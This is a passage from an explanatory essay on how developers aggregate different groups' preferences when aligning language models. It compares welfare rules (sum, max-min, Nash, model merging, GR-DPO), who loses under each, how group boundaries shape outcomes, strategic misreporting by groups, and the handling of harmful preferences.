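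This happens because the merge multiplies the two models' probabilities. Each model gives almost no probability to the other's favourite, but both give some to c. Each group gets 0.56 from the merge, compared with 0.50 from picking one of the two models at random.

The merge also behaves like the sum when the coefficients or the scores change. With coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2, it gives option *a* 88% of the time. If the minority triples its scores, the equal merge gives option *b* 95% of the time, so the minority gains by exaggerating.

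Without a KL penalty, each group's model learns to give that group's favourite response almost every time, and many different sets of logits produce that behaviour. Suppose the majority's training run leaves a's logit 20 above the others, while the minority's shorter run leaves b's logit 10 above the others. Each model gives its group's favourite more than 99.9% of the time. But the equal merge has logits of 10, 5 and 0 for a, b and c, so it gives a 99% of the time and almost never gives c.

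The merge then favours the group whose model trained for longer. As in the earlier quadratic example, rescaling a group's rewards does not change which response its own model prefers, so a group may gain little by lying about their scale. But a group that controls its own training could gain influence by training its model for longer.

### Who loses, and what each rule needs

The table also includes methods that do not use a welfare rule directly. GR-DPO gives more weight to groups whose choices the policy predicts badly.

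| Rule or method | Who tends to lose | What the developer needs | What manipulates it | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, weighted by population | Small groups, unless they have much more at stake | A common unit and the groups' sizes | Exaggerated scores, overstated membership | Moral Machine |
| Sum, each group counting once | Groups with small scores, members of large groups | A common unit | Exaggerated scores, splitting a group | Federated RLHF |
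| Max-min | Everyone else, if one group is hard to please | A common unit and a common zero | Understated scores | MaxMin-RLHF |
| Nash product | Groups with a poor starting point or unusually high stakes | A disagreement point for each group | Playing down a compromise, splitting a group | Multi-party RLHF |
| Equal merge, same KL penalty | The same groups as under the equal sum | Models trained from the same start | Exaggerated scores | Rewarded soups |
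| Equal merge, no KL penalty | Groups with steep rewards or shorter training | Models trained from the same start | Longer training | Rewarded soups |
| One pooled reward model | Minorities with strong preferences | No information about groups | More consistent answers, extra comparisons | Standard RLHF |
| GR-DPO | Groups the model already predicts well | Each annotator's group | Answers that contradict the model's predictions | Opinion survey of five countries |

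A developer who has only rankings can approximate a particular rule by choosing how many points each place in a ranking earns. Armstrong and Mattei calculated the best points to use when every voter's utilities come from the same random distribution. With many voters, each place should earn its average utility under the sum rule, and the average logarithm of its utility under the Nash rule. For the minimum, the best scoring method picks the response that the fewest voters rank last. In the three-response example this is c, which nobody ranks last. Their random model treats every response as equally likely to be a voter's favourite, so the results don't cover groups with stable, opposed preferences.

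### Who defines the groups

The choice of groups can matter more than the choice of rule. Suppose the developer divides the same people by age, and every age group contains 80% majority members and 20% minority members. Each group's average score is then 0.8 for a, 0.2 for b and 0.6 for c. Because these averages are the same for every group, every rule selects a, and the developer could report that all groups were served equally well.

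Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that anyone who claims to represent people's preferences has to state whose preferences define success. In their example, two equally large groups choose option A 80% and 20% of the time, but a model predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second. The model matches the population average of 50% exactly while misrepresenting both groups.

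Smaller groups reveal more of these errors, but the developer knows less about each group. If a group's members are evenly divided on a question, the standard error of the estimated split is 2.5 percentage points with a sample of 400 people and 10 points with a sample of 25. Park and colleagues found the same trade-off when a developer sorts annotators into clusters and trains a model for each. As the number of clusters increases, one term in their bound on the total loss grows because each cluster has less data, and another shrinks because the members of each cluster are more alike.

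Groups can also overlap. A person may be a woman, a Nigerian and a Christian, and a rule that gives each of these groups one vote counts her three times. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a developer cannot simply weight overlapping groups by their population shares and add them up.

### Equal groups or equal people

Suppose the minority splits into two identical groups of 10%. If each group counts once, the sums for a, b and c become 1, 2 and 1.8, so the equal sum switches from c to b. The Nash rule shifts to 17% b and 83% c, which raises the minority's reward from 0.60 to 0.67. Max-min still selects c. The results of the population-weighted rules don't change either, because the two halves together have the same weight as the original minority.

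If the majority splits into four groups of 20% and the minority remains whole, all five groups are the same size, so counting each group once is the same as weighting by population. The equal sum selects a, and the Nash rule selects the even mixture of a and c. A developer who counts groups equally therefore has to justify the group boundaries as well as the rule.

Players who form a larger group can also get less than they would have got by bargaining separately. *Bargaining-based Mobile Data Offloading* (2014) mentions this effect, known as Harsanyi's bargaining paradox.

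The equal average that Srewa and colleagues tested counts every country once, so a person in a small country has more influence than a person in a large one. This may suit a service that countries run jointly, but it is harder to defend for one that treats its users as individuals. Weighting by population avoids this problem and ensures that groups gain nothing by splitting, but it gives them a reason to overstate their membership.

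Counting groups equally also doesn't ensure that they benefit equally. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained separate versions of four language models for 13 US demographic groups. They gave the groups they compared, such as Democrats and Republicans, the same number of training examples. With DPO, every group's models became better at predicting its most common opinions, but the gap between the best- and worst-served groups widened in all five comparisons, and the change was statistically clear for politics, gender and marital status. Democrats started ahead of Republicans and gained more, which roughly doubled the gap between them.

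### Disagreement inside a group

A group's average can hide members who are worse off. Suppose half of the minority scores c at 1 and the other half at 0.2, while everyone in the minority still scores a at 0 and b at 1. The minority's average for c remains 0.6, so max-min with two groups selects c, and a tenth of the population gets 0.2.

If the developer treats the dissenters as a third group, max-min selects an even mixture of a and b, which gives all three groups 0.5. This helps the dissenters but lowers the reward of the rest of the minority from 1 to 0.5 and the majority's from 0.6 to 0.5. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the dissenters have a separate claim to protection, and max-min provides no way to decide that.

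Zhao and colleagues trained on each group's most common answer, which hides even more disagreement. The five-country survey test had the same problem. Zhao and colleagues don't claim to represent the spread of opinion within a group. But if 40% of a group favours one answer and 30% favours each of two others, the training treats the views of the other 60% as wrong.

### Harmful preferences

Using any of these rules also assumes that every group's preferences deserve weight, so a guarantee that protects a vulnerable minority also protects one that wants to harm other people. Suppose b is an insult to the majority and c is not available. Max-min and the Nash rule would both give the insult half the time, because it is the only response the minority values. The population-weighted Nash rule would give it 20% of the time, and the population-weighted sum would never give it.

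Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up utilities, later argued that a social judgement should leave out preferences based on sadism, envy or malice. Rawls held that someone who enjoys seeing others have less liberty has no claim to that enjoyment. Both positions require a moral judgement about which preferences count before any calculation.

A developer can apply that judgement to responses or to people. If c is available, removing b from the list of permitted responses leaves c as the max-min and Nash choice. Excluding the minority's scores would make every rule select a, and the members' legitimate preference for c over a would be ignored because some of them also wanted b.

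The disagreement point also needs to be chosen carefully, because removing b can change it. If it is each group's worst permitted response, the majority's disagreement value rises from 0 to 0.6, since c is now its worst option. The Nash rule then selects an even mixture of a and c, so a filter meant only to block an insult also gives the majority a better bargain.

### The best case for each rule

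Averaging by population is most attractive when a service answers many low-stakes questions and different people are in the minority on each. If everyone is in the minority on a random fifth of the questions, always choosing the equivalent of response *a* gives each person 0.8 on average, compared with 0.6 for always choosing the compromise. This reasoning is close to Harsanyi's argument for equal weights, but it is much weaker when the same people are in the minority on every question.

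Counting each group once in the sum suits a fixed set of parties with equal standing, such as countries that jointly fund a model. It also requires scores that are on a common scale and that the parties cannot easily inflate. The federated survey scores were on a common scale, but the server could not check them.

Max-min is easiest to defend when a low score means serious harm and the developer can measure that harm without asking the groups how strongly they feel. The rate of dangerous errors in medical advice, for example, has the same zero and unit for every group, and a group cannot change it by understating its satisfaction. The developer also needs reason to believe that more training would help the worst-served group.

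The Nash rule has the strongest case when reward models are trained separately and nobody knows how to compare their units. It works best with a few stable groups and a starting point that all of them accept. Exponents based on population suit groups of very different sizes, like the two in the three-response example.

Merging is useful when the developer has not yet chosen a rule, because trying new coefficients requires no new training. Under the conditions that make a merge utilitarian, population shares are a reasonable first choice of coefficients for the population-weighted average.
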